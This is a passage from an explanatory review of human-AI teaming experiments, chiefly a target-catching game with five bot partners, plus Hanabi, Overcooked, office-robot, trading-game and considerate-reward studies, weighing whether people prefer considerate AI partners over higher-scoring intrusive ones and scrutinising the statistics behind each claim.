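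The second experiment was partly a response to this problem. Mayer and colleagues recruited another 93 people for the same game at the same base pay, and offered a 2-dollar bonus if their team's total over the four rounds was in the top half for their condition. Forty earned it. Because the researchers worried that rating the bots on traits such as teamwork might influence the choice that followed, they had each participant rate first in one block and choose first in the other, and varied which order came first.

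The Honda Research Institute funded the study and helped design it and analyze the data. Four of the seven authors work there, though the authors declare no competing interests. The researchers have published their data, their code, and a version of the game that anyone can play with each of the five bots.

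## The target-catching experiment: whom people chose and how the teams scored

Ignorant, the partner that takes no account of the person's clicks, scored the most points for itself of the five partners, and the people playing with it scored the fewest. This was true whether the arena held up to five targets or up to 15. To allow for luck in which targets appeared, Mayer and colleagues measured each score as a share of the points available in the round.

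With five targets, people scored highest when playing with Delay, which pauses between catches, and next highest with Divide, which keeps to its own half. With 15 targets, they scored highest with Bottom-Feeder, which goes for the least valuable targets. Their scores varied less from partner to partner with 15 targets, probably because someone who loses a target in a crowded arena can soon find another.

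The two players' scores moved in opposite directions, so the team totals differed less. With five targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, closely followed by teams with Omit, which leaves the person's target alone. With 15, teams with Omit were slightly ahead. The cost rule predicts this pattern, because respecting a claim lowers the team's score more when there are few other targets to catch.

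### Did Omit's teams really do as well?

Mayer and colleagues write that the team with Omit "performed as well as, and sometimes better than" the one with Ignorant. How far the data support this depends on a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Here the first hypothesis is that the two kinds of team differ and the second is that they don't. The paper uses these conventional thresholds:

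- Above 10 is strong evidence of a difference, and 3 to 10 is moderate evidence.
- Below 1/10 is strong evidence of no difference, and 1/10 to 1/3 is moderate evidence.
- Anything between 1/3 and 3 leaves the question open.

When the researchers compared people's own scores with each considerate partner to those with Ignorant, the Bayes factor with five targets was above 100, so those differences are about as certain as an experiment of this size can make them. For the team scores of Omit and Ignorant with 15 targets, the Bayes factor was between 0.4 and 1, depending on prior assumptions about the likely size of a difference. This leans towards no difference but doesn't reach the paper's threshold for moderate evidence.

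"Sometimes better" describes a lead that could easily be chance, and "as well as" means that the researchers didn't find a difference. For a firmer test, they would decide in advance how many points the team could lose before the loss mattered, then show that the real gap is smaller than that.

The claim also depends on a single partner, Omit. If team performance is the priority, Mayer and colleagues recommend Ignorant or Omit and leave out the other three considerate partners. Those three all follow Omit's rule, but they also give up half the arena, some time, or the valuable targets nobody has claimed. These extra concessions seem to lower the team's score. Leaving the person's own target alone lowered it little or not at all, at least in this game and with this planner.

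### Which partners people chose

The table gives the percentage of its pairings in which people chose each partner.

| Partner | Up to 5 targets | Up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

Ignorant lost to every other partner in both conditions. Its best result was 29%, against Omit and against Bottom-Feeder with 15 targets, and its worst was 14%, against Divide, also with 15.

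People chose Omit over Ignorant 82% of the time with five targets and 71% of the time with 15. Only about 29 people compared each pair, so a Bayes factor is useful for judging the strength of this evidence. Suppose 23 of 28 people, or 82%, chose Omit. If people had no preference, the probability of exactly that count would be about 0.0004. If instead every level of support for Omit was equally likely beforehand, the probability would be 1/29, or about 0.034. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the second probability to the first, which is about 94. With 20 of 28 people, or 71%, it drops to about 3. The direct comparison is therefore convincing with five targets and borderline with 15. Taken together, though, Ignorant's losses to all four partners leave little doubt that people disliked it in both conditions.

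People's choices depended on more than whether a partner left their claimed target alone. They also had clear preferences among the four considerate partners, none of which tries to take a claimed target. With five targets, 77% preferred Omit to Delay. With 15, 84% preferred Omit to Bottom-Feeder, and 71% preferred Divide to Omit.

People weren't just trying to raise their own scores, either. Delay gave them their highest scores with five targets, but they chose it only half the time. Bottom-Feeder gave them their highest scores with 15 targets, and they chose it even less often.

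Bottom-Feeder's fall from first place to fourth suggests that people do care about a partner's skill. Mayer and colleagues point out that when targets are scarce, it behaves almost exactly like Omit, because there is little left to choose from. When targets are plentiful, it passes up valuable ones that nobody is chasing, and the waste is easy to see. With 15 targets, participants rated it less competent than every other partner, including Ignorant. They also said that its playing style was unlike their own, so competence may not be the only reason for its fall.

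### A model of the choices

To find out what drove people's choices, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank things that people compare two at a time. Each partner X has a utility U, and the model relates the difference between two utilities to the odds of choosing one partner over the other:

log(P(choose X) / P(choose Y)) = U_X − U_Y

If the utilities are equal, each partner has a 50% chance of being chosen. If X's utility is higher by 1, the odds of choosing X are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance.

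The utilities are unknown, so the model builds them from things the researchers measured. For each measure, it takes X's value minus Y's and multiplies the difference by a weight β:

U_X − U_Y = β₀ + β₁(x₁ − y₁) + β₂(x₂ − y₂) + …

The β₀ term covers any tendency to favour whichever bot came first. Mayer and colleagues put five objective measures into the model: the person's score, the AI's score, score inequality (the absolute difference between the two), the number of times the AI stole a target, and the number of times the players' paths crossed. For each measure they report a Bayes factor, which here compares versions of the model with and without that measure.

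| Objective measure | Bayes factor, 5 targets | Bayes factor, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Steals by the AI | about 8,100 | 2.5 |
| Score inequality | 7.1 | 272 |
| The person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The AI's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Path crossings | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Someone who starts out thinking a measure is as likely to matter as not can read these numbers as odds. After seeing the five-target data, they should be almost certain that steals matter and about 88% sure that inequality does. With 15 targets, they should be almost certain that inequality matters but only about 71% sure that steals do.

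As expected, people were less likely to choose a partner when steals or inequality were higher. With five targets, the weight on steals is −0.745, so one more unit on the model's scale roughly halves the odds of choosing a partner, which lowers a 50% chance to 32%. The weight on inequality is −0.30 with five targets and −0.47 with 15. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the effect of steals is less clear with 15 targets because the players have fewer occasions to compete.

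### Steals, or just Ignorant?

The result for steals with five targets comes closest to showing that people dislike intrusion itself. People still avoided the partner that stole more when the model controlled for both players' scores and the gap between them. A person who only wanted points, or only minded being behind, would not be expected to do this.

But Ignorant is the only one of the five partners that can choose to chase a claimed target, because it has no data on the person's clicks. The others steal only by accident, when a target is in the way. As the researchers expected, Ignorant stole the most. The number of steals is therefore also a good indicator of whether the partner was Ignorant, and people may have disliked Ignorant for reasons other than stealing. Perhaps it crowded them, or its cross-hair kept appearing on the target they were chasing even when they got there first.

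A simple calculation suggests that this is a real problem. Mayer and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to 90% of the choices and predicting the remaining 10%, repeating this until they had predicted every choice. With all the objective measures together (scores, gaps, steals and crossings), the model was right 62% of the time in both conditions. A rule that always predicts that people will reject Ignorant, and guesses at random for pairs without it, would do about as well. If all ten pairs were equally common, the percentages for each pair imply that this rule would be right 62% of the time with five targets and 61% with 15.

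Always guessing the more popular partner in each pair would be right even more often, around 70% of the time, though that rule has an unfair advantage because it is based on the same choices it predicts. Either way, people were responding to something about the partners that the five measures didn't capture.

The study's public data would allow a more direct test of why people rejected Ignorant. Some of the people who played with it must have lost many more targets than others. If those people also rejected it more often, the steals would be the likely cause.

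Participants' comments do point towards intrusion. Four people classified the comments as positive or negative and labelled what each was about, and three then matched the labels to the eight statements in the questionnaire. Teamwork was the most common topic, and the comments on Ignorant mostly described a bad teammate. One participant liked Bottom-Feeder because it "didn't try to fight for" the targets they wanted. Another liked Divide because it kept its distance and didn't make them feel "crowded or pressured", which concerns having enough space as much as having their claims respected.

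### Does skill matter?

Mayer and colleagues conclude that neither the AI's actual performance nor people's opinion of it significantly influenced their preferences. They base this on Bayes factors of 1.4 and 0.8 for the AI's score, and 1.4 and 1.5 for its competence rating. The Bayes factors for the person's own score were similar.

These numbers are inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds, so although the experiment found several things that matter to people, it did not establish that anything else is unimportant to them. Evidence that skill makes no difference would require a Bayes factor below 1/3, and none of the measures or ratings reached that in either condition. The lowest of the 26 values was 0.6, for path crossings.

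The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a large effect. With five targets, under the model, there is a 95% probability that the weight on the AI's score is between −0.20 and 1.22. At the top of that range, a one-unit increase in an AI's score would more than triple the odds of choosing that partner.

Another problem is that the researchers compute score inequality from the two scores. If the person scored 55 and the gap is 20, the AI must have scored either 75 or 35. So once the model includes the person's score and the gap, the AI's score adds almost nothing. With this much overlap, the model can't properly separate the effects of the three measures, and a Bayes factor near 1 for each score is about what one would expect even if scores mattered a lot.

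This also affects how to interpret the inequality result. When an AI that is already ahead gets better at the game, the inequality grows. If people then like the AI less, its skill has lowered their preference for it, though a designer might have hoped skill would raise it.

Inequity aversion would explain this pattern. Mayer and colleagues report that people minded being behind the AI more than being ahead of it, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, but the evidence for this asymmetry is thin. The model uses the absolute gap, so it can't distinguish being 20 points behind from being 20 points ahead. The asymmetry comes from a plot of ten average scores, one for each partner in each condition, and those partners and conditions differ in many other ways.

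The researchers also interpret the result as reflecting participants' wish to contribute meaningfully to the team. They had asked participants a related question, whether they contributed more than the bot, but the answers had no clear effect on choice (Bayes factors of 2.7 and 1.6). This doesn't support the interpretation, but it doesn't refute it either, because people might want to contribute meaningfully without wanting to do the larger share.

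One comparison does support the view that people reject skilled intruders. With five targets, participants rated Ignorant as competent as Divide and Delay, but in the direct choices 76% preferred Divide to Ignorant and 79% preferred Delay to Ignorant. This is good evidence that competence isn't enough to make up for whatever participants disliked about Ignorant. But Bottom-Feeder's decline suggests that competence still matters.

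### What the ratings can explain

When Mayer and colleagues replaced the objective measures with people's ratings of the bots, the model predicted 84% of choices with five targets and 81% with 15. Which ratings mattered depended on the number of targets.

With five, the ratings with the strongest effects were that the person and the bot were a team (Bayes factor of about 7,400) and that they had a similar playing style (about 5,300). With 15, the teamwork rating no longer had a clear effect, and the strongest ratings were that the bot was fun to play with (about 240,000) and easy to play with (about 290). Only the ratings for similar playing style and for whether the bot understood the person's intentions passed the threshold of 3 in both conditions. The rating for understanding intentions, with Bayes factors of 5 and 42, is the closest to a measure of whether the bot was considerate.

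Someone who has just said that the green bot was more fun to play with will naturally say that they prefer to play with it. The two answers are nearly the same, so the high accuracy of predicting one from the other explains little about why the person liked that bot. Predicting the preference from objective measures is much harder, because it means predicting an opinion from events in the game. These results therefore don't establish that people choose partners by how they feel about them rather than by results.

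In the second experiment, people rated the bots either before or after choosing one. The ratings predicted 78% of choices when they came first and 79% when they came afterwards, while the objective measures predicted 62% either way. So rating the bots first doesn't seem to have created the preferences. But one overall impression may still shape both the ratings and the choice, whichever comes first.

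The order did affect which bot people leaned towards. Those who rated the bots first leaned towards the first one they had played with, and those who chose straight away leaned towards the second. In the first experiment, the lean towards the first bot was large with 15 targets, with the model's estimate being about a 75% chance of choosing it over a second bot with identical ratings. The researchers balanced which partner came first, so this shouldn't have favoured any of the five, but it does show that some people's preferences were weak.

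### What the bonus changed

Mayer and colleagues offered a $2 bonus in the second experiment to see whether money would make people more likely to choose higher-scoring partners such as Ignorant.

| Partner | Chosen without the bonus | Chosen with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | 64% | 74% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 49% | 59% |
| Delay | 58% | 43% |
| Divide | 59% | 42% |
| Ignorant | 22% | 31% |

They report strong evidence that Omit gained and Divide lost, and no evidence of change for the other three. They attribute this to the bonus drawing people to the partner that was both considerate and good for the team score, which seems reasonable.

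The details are less certain. If the researchers spread the partners evenly, participants had about 74 chances to choose each one in the second experiment and about 230 in the first. That puts the margin of error on a change between the two experiments at around 12 percentage points. Divide's loss of 17 points therefore looks real, but Omit's gain of 10 could be chance, despite a reported Bayes factor above 100. The first-experiment figures for Delay and Bottom-Feeder also don't match the separate results for five and 15 targets, which average 52% and about 56%. Ignorant's rise of nine points is within the margin of error, though it is in the direction one would expect if money made people more tolerant of intrusion.

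The larger problem is that participants' choice of bot didn't affect their bonus. They chose after playing with the bots, and both bots came back in new colours for the second block whichever one they had picked. They could earn the $2 by playing well with both partners and then name whichever they liked. Participants in both experiments could avoid Ignorant without giving up any money.

Ignorant and Omit produced nearly the same team scores, so even a bonus tied to the choice would have given people little reason to pick Ignorant over Omit. A bonus for the person's own points would have given them a reason to avoid Ignorant. Whatever the bonus, the experiment could not have shown whether people reject an intrusive partner no matter how skilled it is, because none of the five partners took people's targets and still left them clearly better off.

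In a study with 241 people, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that the team's final score in the cooperative card game Hanabi was a comparatively poor predictor of which AI teammates people preferred. This finding is a more direct reason than a Bayes factor near 1 to doubt that performance decides preference.

The target game therefore can't establish that people dislike intrusion whatever the partner's skill. It does support the narrower claim that when an intrusive partner brings the team little or no extra score, most people would rather play with a considerate one, even if they think the intruder is just as competent. Nobody asked the participants about trust, so they might still have been willing to depend on Ignorant to catch the points. The result for Omit is probably the most useful for designers. A single change to what the planner could see turned the least popular partner into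 one that people chose nearly two-thirds of the time. The change lowered the team's score at most slightly with five targets and did not detectably lower it with 15.

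## Other shared-task experiments: does liking follow performance?

In the target game, most people rejected Ignorant even though its teams scored about as well as Omit's. Other researchers have recorded both scores and opinions in a card game, cooking games, a simulated office and a trading game. Most set out to compare ways of training or controlling an AI, and few gave it much chance to take over something a person had started, so their experiments are better evidence on whether people like high-scoring partners than on whether they mind intrusive ones.

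### Hanabi: a weak link between score and liking

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score one point per card, for a maximum of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited supply of hints, such as pointing out all the red cards in the partner's hand. Because players have little other information about a partner, one might expect them to judge the partner mainly by the score.

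In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play three games with each of two bots. One, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. The other learned the game through Other-Play, the training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned bot and to prefer it. But scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), and people preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure.

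People's ratings of how well the team played rose slightly with the score (correlations of about 0.28), but their ratings of the bot's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. Apparently they could tell when a game had gone well but didn't credit the bot for it.

That experiment had only one learned bot, so it was unclear whether people would dislike other learned bots too. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight bots with 241 people. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, and the first game of each set was practice. They earned $5 plus a dollar for every point in their average score, so a better partner could increase their pay. After each set they answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers combined the answers into a teamwork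 rating from 0 to 35.

The correlation between team score and teamwork rating was 0.35, so score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings (0.35 squared). One of the eight bots picked its moves at random, and people gave it the lowest ratings. Without that bot, the correlation drops to 0.20, or 4% of the variation, and ten extra points in the game go with a rating only about two points higher.

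People differ in how generously they rate, which would weaken this correlation even if score mattered a lot to them. But the same differences would weaken the correlations for other measures too, and some of those were slightly stronger. With the random bot excluded, for example, the variety of a bot's moves had a correlation of 0.30 with its ratings.

Bots seem to have received lower ratings when they made visibly bad moves, such as discarding a card they already knew they could play for a point. Siu and colleagues estimate that each extra percentage point of these discards lowers the rating by nine points. This estimate calls for caution because the rate ranged only from about zero to half a percentage point among the seven non-random bots. The correlation between these discards and ratings was −0.20, no stronger than the correlation between score and ratings.

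More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the bot had played, 43% were for cards the bot already knew would fail.

The experiment also settled whether people object to learned partners as such, a question left open in 2021. They evidently don't, since they gave some of their highest ratings to bots trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method that limits how far a bot relies on private conventions. They again gave the Other-Play bot low ratings, although it had the highest average score of the eight bots when the researchers paired it with unfamiliar AI partners.

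An AI can't intrude on a person's task in Hanabi, because each player can play or discard only their own cards. So people can dislike a partner that scores well even when it doesn't intrude. This suggests another reason why people might have rejected Ignorant in the target game. When Ignorant chases a target that the person is about to catch while other targets drift away, it appears to be playing badly, and people may dislike that even if they don't want to make the catch themselves.

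### Cases where people prefer the higher scorer

Liking follows performance much more closely in some cooking games. In *Overcooked*, two players share a kitchen, where they make onion soup and deliver it. In *Controllable Complementarity*, Chase McDonald and Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon University had 59 people play short rounds in five kitchens, with two AI partners in turn in each. One partner had learned by self-play, and the other by behaviour shaping, which exposes the AI to more varied habits in training.

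In four of the five kitchens, teams delivered significantly more dishes with the second partner, and most people preferred it. In the fifth, where one player has to pass all the supplies to the other, teams scored no higher with it and people didn't prefer it.

A newer experiment with 66 people found an even larger preference for the highest-scoring AI. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), teams averaged 476 points with an AI that predicts its partner's intentions, compared with 370 and 356 with two other AIs. After playing with all three, 73% of people ranked the intention-predicting AI first. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports that its AI scored higher without receiving substantially worse ratings for fluency, trust or satisfaction.

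These results count against any general claim that people don't care about performance, but they don't show that people care about the score itself. A partner that predicts what someone will do probably gets in their way less and helps the team score more, so people may have chosen it for either reason.

### Letting people set the AI's behaviour

McDonald and Gonzalez ran a second experiment to learn what people like in a partner apart from its score. They used behaviour shaping again, this time because it lets a person adjust the AI. During training, the AI receives the team's reward R plus personal rewards for particular actions:

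r = R + ω₁ψ₁ + ω₂ψ₂ + ω₃ψ₃

Each ψ is 1 when the AI itself performs a particular action and 0 otherwise. The three actions are delivering a dish, putting an onion in the pot and putting soup in a dish. The AI receives the weights ω as input, and they change at random from one training game to the next, so it learns a different way of playing for each combination. After training, a person can set each weight to "Discourage" (−1), "Neutral" (0) or "Encourage" (1).

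This gives people a way to keep a job for themselves. A delivery earns the team 1 point whoever makes it. If the weight on deliveries is −1, the AI nets 0 from making one itself but still gains 1 when the person does. It therefore has a reason to help the person make deliveries and not make them itself.

McDonald and Gonzalez had 116 people play in two kitchens each and paid them a bonus for every dish. Sometimes participants could choose the AI's settings, sometimes they could see the settings but not change them, and sometimes the settings were hidden. After three rounds with each kind of partner, they chose one kind for a final round. Unlike the choice in the target game, this one had consequences, because they then played with that partner for money.

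Most participants chose the partner they could control, according to a model that accounts for their scores with each. They also rated their partners on a 21-step scale after every round. At the same score, they rated the controllable partner 1.39 steps more enjoyable than one with hidden settings. An extra dish in the round raised enjoyment by 1.23 steps, slightly less than control did. Control had a similar effect on how effective they thought the partner was.

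Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the AI seem more predictable, but had no clear effect on how enjoyable or effective people found it. So predictability alone doesn't explain why people liked having control.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings would have scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners. The pattern also looks like a division of labour, in which the person tells the AI to handle the onions and leave the deliveries to them. Or participants may not have known which settings scored best, since they had only a few rounds to find out.

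Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to testing claimed tasks, because a person who discourages the AI from delivering dishes has in effect claimed the deliveries. Participants also gave higher ratings to partners that seemed to follow their settings, especially when the participants had chosen the settings themselves. But McDonald and Gonzalez did not vary whether the AI obeyed, and did not count how often it took over a task someone had claimed.

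### Good scores with little cooperation

A team can also score well without the partners doing much together. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) developed a way to count cooperation in *Overcooked* separately from the score. They look for pairs of actions in which one player makes the other's action possible. If the AI puts an onion on a counter and the person picks it up and cooks it, that counts as one constructive interdependence. The item has to end up in a finished soup, and passing it back and forth doesn't count.

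After a pilot with five students, the researchers paired 31 others with AI agents trained by four existing methods. The correlation between the team's reward and its constructive interdependencies was 0.81 in the kitchen where neither player can make soup alone, and 0.19 in the kitchen where each player can do everything.

The correlation in the first kitchen is high partly because every soup there requires someone to pass three onions and a dish across a counter, so more soups require more handovers. The reported averages show almost exactly one handover for every five points with all four agents. The correlation of 0.19 is more informative because players in that kitchen can choose whether to pass items.

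In that kitchen, the agents missed between 70% and 98% of the openings people gave them. Even the agent trained with hidden-utility self-play, which is meant to account for people's habits, missed 81%. Some of these openings may not have been real invitations, since an onion left on a counter counts as one even if the person just wanted to free their hands. But in a separate test, where a scripted partner kept passing onions according to a fixed cooperative plan, two of the four agents never used any.

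Interdependence is not a measure of consideration. In the target game, an ideal considerate partner would leave the person's target alone and catch others, without any handovers. In a kitchen, an agent that ignores an onion on the counter might be oblivious to its partner, or it might be making its own soup without getting in anyone's way. Biswas and colleagues did not report how much people liked the agents, so we can't tell from their experiment whether participants minded.

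The researchers also rewarded agents for constructive interdependence during training. In preliminary tests, the agents cooperated more and their task reward stayed about the same. This fits the idea that a cooperative AI doesn't have to lower the team's score, but the training curves come from simulated play, not games with people.

### Showing people what the AI has inferred

An AI might also take a person's aims into account without the person noticing. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested whether it helps to show people the AI's current guess about their goal. In their task, the person controls a worker who walks to one of several numbered stations, and the AI controls a fetcher that has to bring the right tool there. The AI doesn't know which station the person has chosen, so it infers this from their movements. The pair's goal is to take as few steps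 as possible.

Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If two stations are equally likely and the worker steps away from one, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.025 before rescaling. After rescaling, the other station's probability is 0.5/0.525, or about 95.2%, just above the 95% at which the fetcher commits to it.

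The researchers recruited 313 people and analysed data from 279. One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, another could see this by pressing a button, and the third never saw it. The number of steps was almost identical across the groups (p = 0.97). Satisfaction did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11), nor did how demanding people found the task.

The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". The researchers based this conclusion on a thematic analysis of people's written comments, which they did with ChatGPT and the first author then checked. Among people who never saw the fetcher's guesses, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour. Among those who always saw them, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it. The comments suggest that people who saw the guesses understood the fetcher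 better and changed how they played. They are weak evidence that people enjoyed working with it more, because the satisfaction ratings showed no clear effect.

The fetcher tried to serve the person's goal in all three groups, and only it could fetch the tools, so this experiment did not vary how considerate or intrusive the fetcher was. It does suggest that displaying what a considerate AI has inferred is unlikely to help much on its own.

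### Initiative in the shared office

In the 2024 office experiment, *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*, Vildan Salikutluk and colleagues compared partners that took different amounts of initiative. They assigned ten people to each of the four autonomy settings and ten more to an adaptive robot that switched between settings as the situation changed. Everyone played three eight-minute rounds.

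| Robot's autonomy | Average team reward | "The agent is intelligent" (1 to 5) | "The agent was helpful" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Low | 197 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Moderate | 203 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| High | 211 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The paper reports that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in reward was statistically significant. Rewards within each group typically varied by more than 30 points, so the adaptive robot's 9-point lead over the high-autonomy robot could easily be chance. People rated the adaptive robot as significantly more intelligent than the one with no autonomy, and about as helpful as the robots with moderate and high autonomy.

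The comments are more relevant to intrusion than the scores. People wanted the robot to sort books and answer the doorbell without waiting for permission, but they disliked it when the robot suggested changes to their own work. For instance, it might ask someone who was sorting books to put them on a rack so that it could sort them. Three participants said this interrupted their work, and another described such requests as "going against my own plans". With the high-autonomy robot, people answered only 15% of the suggestions.

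One would expect this if people welcome initiative on unclaimed work and dislike interference with claimed work, but Salikutluk and colleagues did not design the experiment to test that. The robot could only ask for the books, and a counter separated its workspace from the person's, so it had little opportunity to take over the person's work. Some people may also have found the messages annoying simply because they had to let go of the arrow keys and use the mouse to reply.

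Amitai and colleagues cite an earlier human-robot experiment in which people felt interrupted when a robot asked about their intentions, although the researchers measured no interference. A partner that asks before every action would avoid intruding, but people might not like it much better.

### The trading game: a case for letting the AI act

The trading game is the most serious challenge to the idea that teams do well when people keep their tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave people the same language model as an Advisor, a Coach or a Delegate, so the model's ability can't explain the different results. People preferred the Advisor, which left the decision to them, but groups gained most with the Delegate, which could act on their behalf.

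The researchers measured each group's gains as a share of the most it could have gained from trading. They compared these shares with those from an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI reached 54%. According to their statistical model, groups with the Advisor also reached 54%, those with the Coach 56%, and those with the Delegate 62%.

This seems to be because people filtered out some of the model's best ideas. On their own, they tended to propose cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, while the Delegate proposed larger and less even exchanges that could benefit both sides. People with an Advisor used it for 55% of their offers, but sent its recommendation unchanged in only 71% of those cases. So roughly 39% of all their offers came straight from the model, compared with 49% for people with a Delegate. If people mostly rejected or changed the unusual offers, as Zhu and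 colleagues suggest, that difference could matter more than its size implies.

The Delegate also seems to have benefited players who didn't use it. In games with the Delegate, people who never used it for an offer still gained 22% more than players in the earlier experiment without AI. The researchers estimate that almost half of the Delegate's total benefit went to these non-users. This strengthens the challenge, because someone who keeps control for their own satisfaction may be costing other people money as well as themselves.

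The size of these effects is uncertain. The advantage of Delegate groups over groups without AI has a p-value of 0.034, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. For non-users, the corrected value is 0.16. Players chose whether to use the Delegate, so the non-users may have been better traders to begin with.

The preference for the Advisor over the Delegate is much clearer (corrected p < 0.001). About a fifth of participants wanted no AI at all. One person who chose the Advisor liked still having "full control".

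It's less clear that people who chose the Advisor knowingly gave up money for control. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the model traded better than people do, and they had little chance to find out in nine turns with each kind of help. On average, access to the Delegate raised an individual's gains by an estimated 16%, with a corrected p-value of 0.20. That is just above the 8% to 15% that people gave up for control in the quiz experiment, so even a player who knew about the gain might reasonably have turned down the Delegate.

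How far this applies to other shared work depends on how the partners' actions affect each other. Players in the trading game take turns, and a trade happens only if another player accepts it. The Delegate can't collide with anyone or take something they were about to get, and when it finds a good trade, the other party gains too. An AI that acts more often therefore tends to create opportunities for people in that game. In the target game, it tends to remove them, because every target the AI catches is one that the person can't have.

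The Delegate also acted only when its user asked it to, which makes it a considerate partner by the definition used here. Its success is therefore not evidence in favor of egocentric partners.

### How much performance people would give up

None of these experiments gradually raised a partner's performance to find when people would accept a less pleasant way of working. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, came closer with a hypothetical choice. Participants acted as managers who had to give each project to either a human worker or an AI, knowing how accurately each would do it and how much the human would enjoy it compared with their other work.

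In the first experiment, with 200 people, about 3.5 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. When the AI was 10 points more accurate, the typical manager would still give the project to the human if that person would enjoy it at least 35 points more than their other work. Managers gave enjoyment more weight when the project was unpleasant than when it was pleasant.

Another 600 people also learned how much was at stake. One point of accuracy was worth 3.0 points of enjoyment in low-stakes projects, 4.0 in medium-stakes ones and 6.1 in high-stakes ones. If people judge their own partners in the same way, a considerate AI should have a greater advantage in low-stakes work, including most experimental games, than in high-stakes work.

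That assumption is quite uncertain, because the managers were deciding about someone else's enjoyment and nobody did the work. People might care more about their own enjoyment than a manager would, or might mind losing a task they had started more than never getting it.

### Which experiments involve intrusion?

The table shows what each group of researchers changed, and whether the AI could have taken over a claimed task.

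| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Could the AI intrude? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, Siu and colleagues (2021) and Siu and colleagues (2025) | The bot | No, because players use only their own cards |
| Cooking, McDonald and Gonzalez | The training method, then people's control over the AI | Yes, in kitchens where both can do the same jobs |
| Cooking, Biswas and colleagues | The agent and the kitchen | Yes, in the kitchen where cooperation is optional |
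| Tool fetching, Amitai and colleagues | Whether people saw the AI's guesses | No, because only the AI fetches tools |
| Office work, Salikutluk and colleagues | The robot's initiative | Only in a few shared jobs, such as answering the door |
| Trading, Zhu and colleagues | Whether the AI advised, commented or acted | No, because it acted only when asked |

Mayer and colleagues varied intrusion by comparing Ignorant with Omit, but none of these experiments did. The Hanabi and trading experiments show only that liking and performance can diverge. In the second *Overcooked* experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, people valued control when the score was the same, and in the office experiment there were a few complaints about interference. People might react differently to an AI that took over their work.

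Researchers could test this with *Overcooked*. A player carrying an empty dish towards a finished soup has visibly started to serve it, so an AI that gets there first is intruding. Researchers could compare two versions of an AI that cook equally well and differ only in whether they wait for the player. They could then gradually speed up the version that doesn't wait and see when people begin to choose it, to test whether skill makes up for intrusion.

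## AI partners trained to serve the person's aims

In the target game, Omit leaves claimed targets alone because a programmer gave it that rule, which works because a click marks each claim. Most shared work has no such signal, and no designer can list every form a claim might take. Several research groups have therefore tried to train AI to be considerate, by rewarding it for what people achieve or by choosing training examples that leave certain work to people.

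Almost all of these studies train the AI to pursue something that usually goes along with respecting claims, such as the person's score or freedom of action, rather than to respect claims as such. It therefore matters what the AI does when pursuing that goal would mean taking over a task the person has claimed. The choice of comparison partner also matters, because a considerate AI could outperform a weak partner and still fall well short of the best.

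### A reward for what others can still do

A designer who rewards an AI for a single goal gives it no reason to avoid wrecking other people's plans along the way. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the reward for what others can still achieve once the AI has finished. Suppose an action takes the AI from state s to state s′. Its reward r is then:

While it is still working: r = α₁·r₁

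When it finishes: r = α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(s′)

Here r₁ is the AI's original reward, and γ is the usual weight on later rewards. V(s′) is the total reward that somebody else can expect if they start from s′. The AI may not know who comes next or what they want, so the formula averages over possible versions of V, weighted by their probabilities P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the AI's own reward and other people's expected rewards count. If α₂ is 0, the AI is egocentric. The 2022 conference version describes the resulting behaviour as ranging from "self-centred to self-less".

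If the others work at the same time as the AI, the formula is simpler. At each step the AI gets its own reward plus α₂ times its partner's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried this in a small grid world modelled on the game *Minecraft*. The AI and its partner each have to collect wood and a hammer, make a box in the factory and leave. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. Each step takes away a point, and a partner that can't finish loses another 100.

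| Weight on the partner (α₂) | What the AI does | AI's score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits until the partner has used the key | −33 | −25 | −58 |

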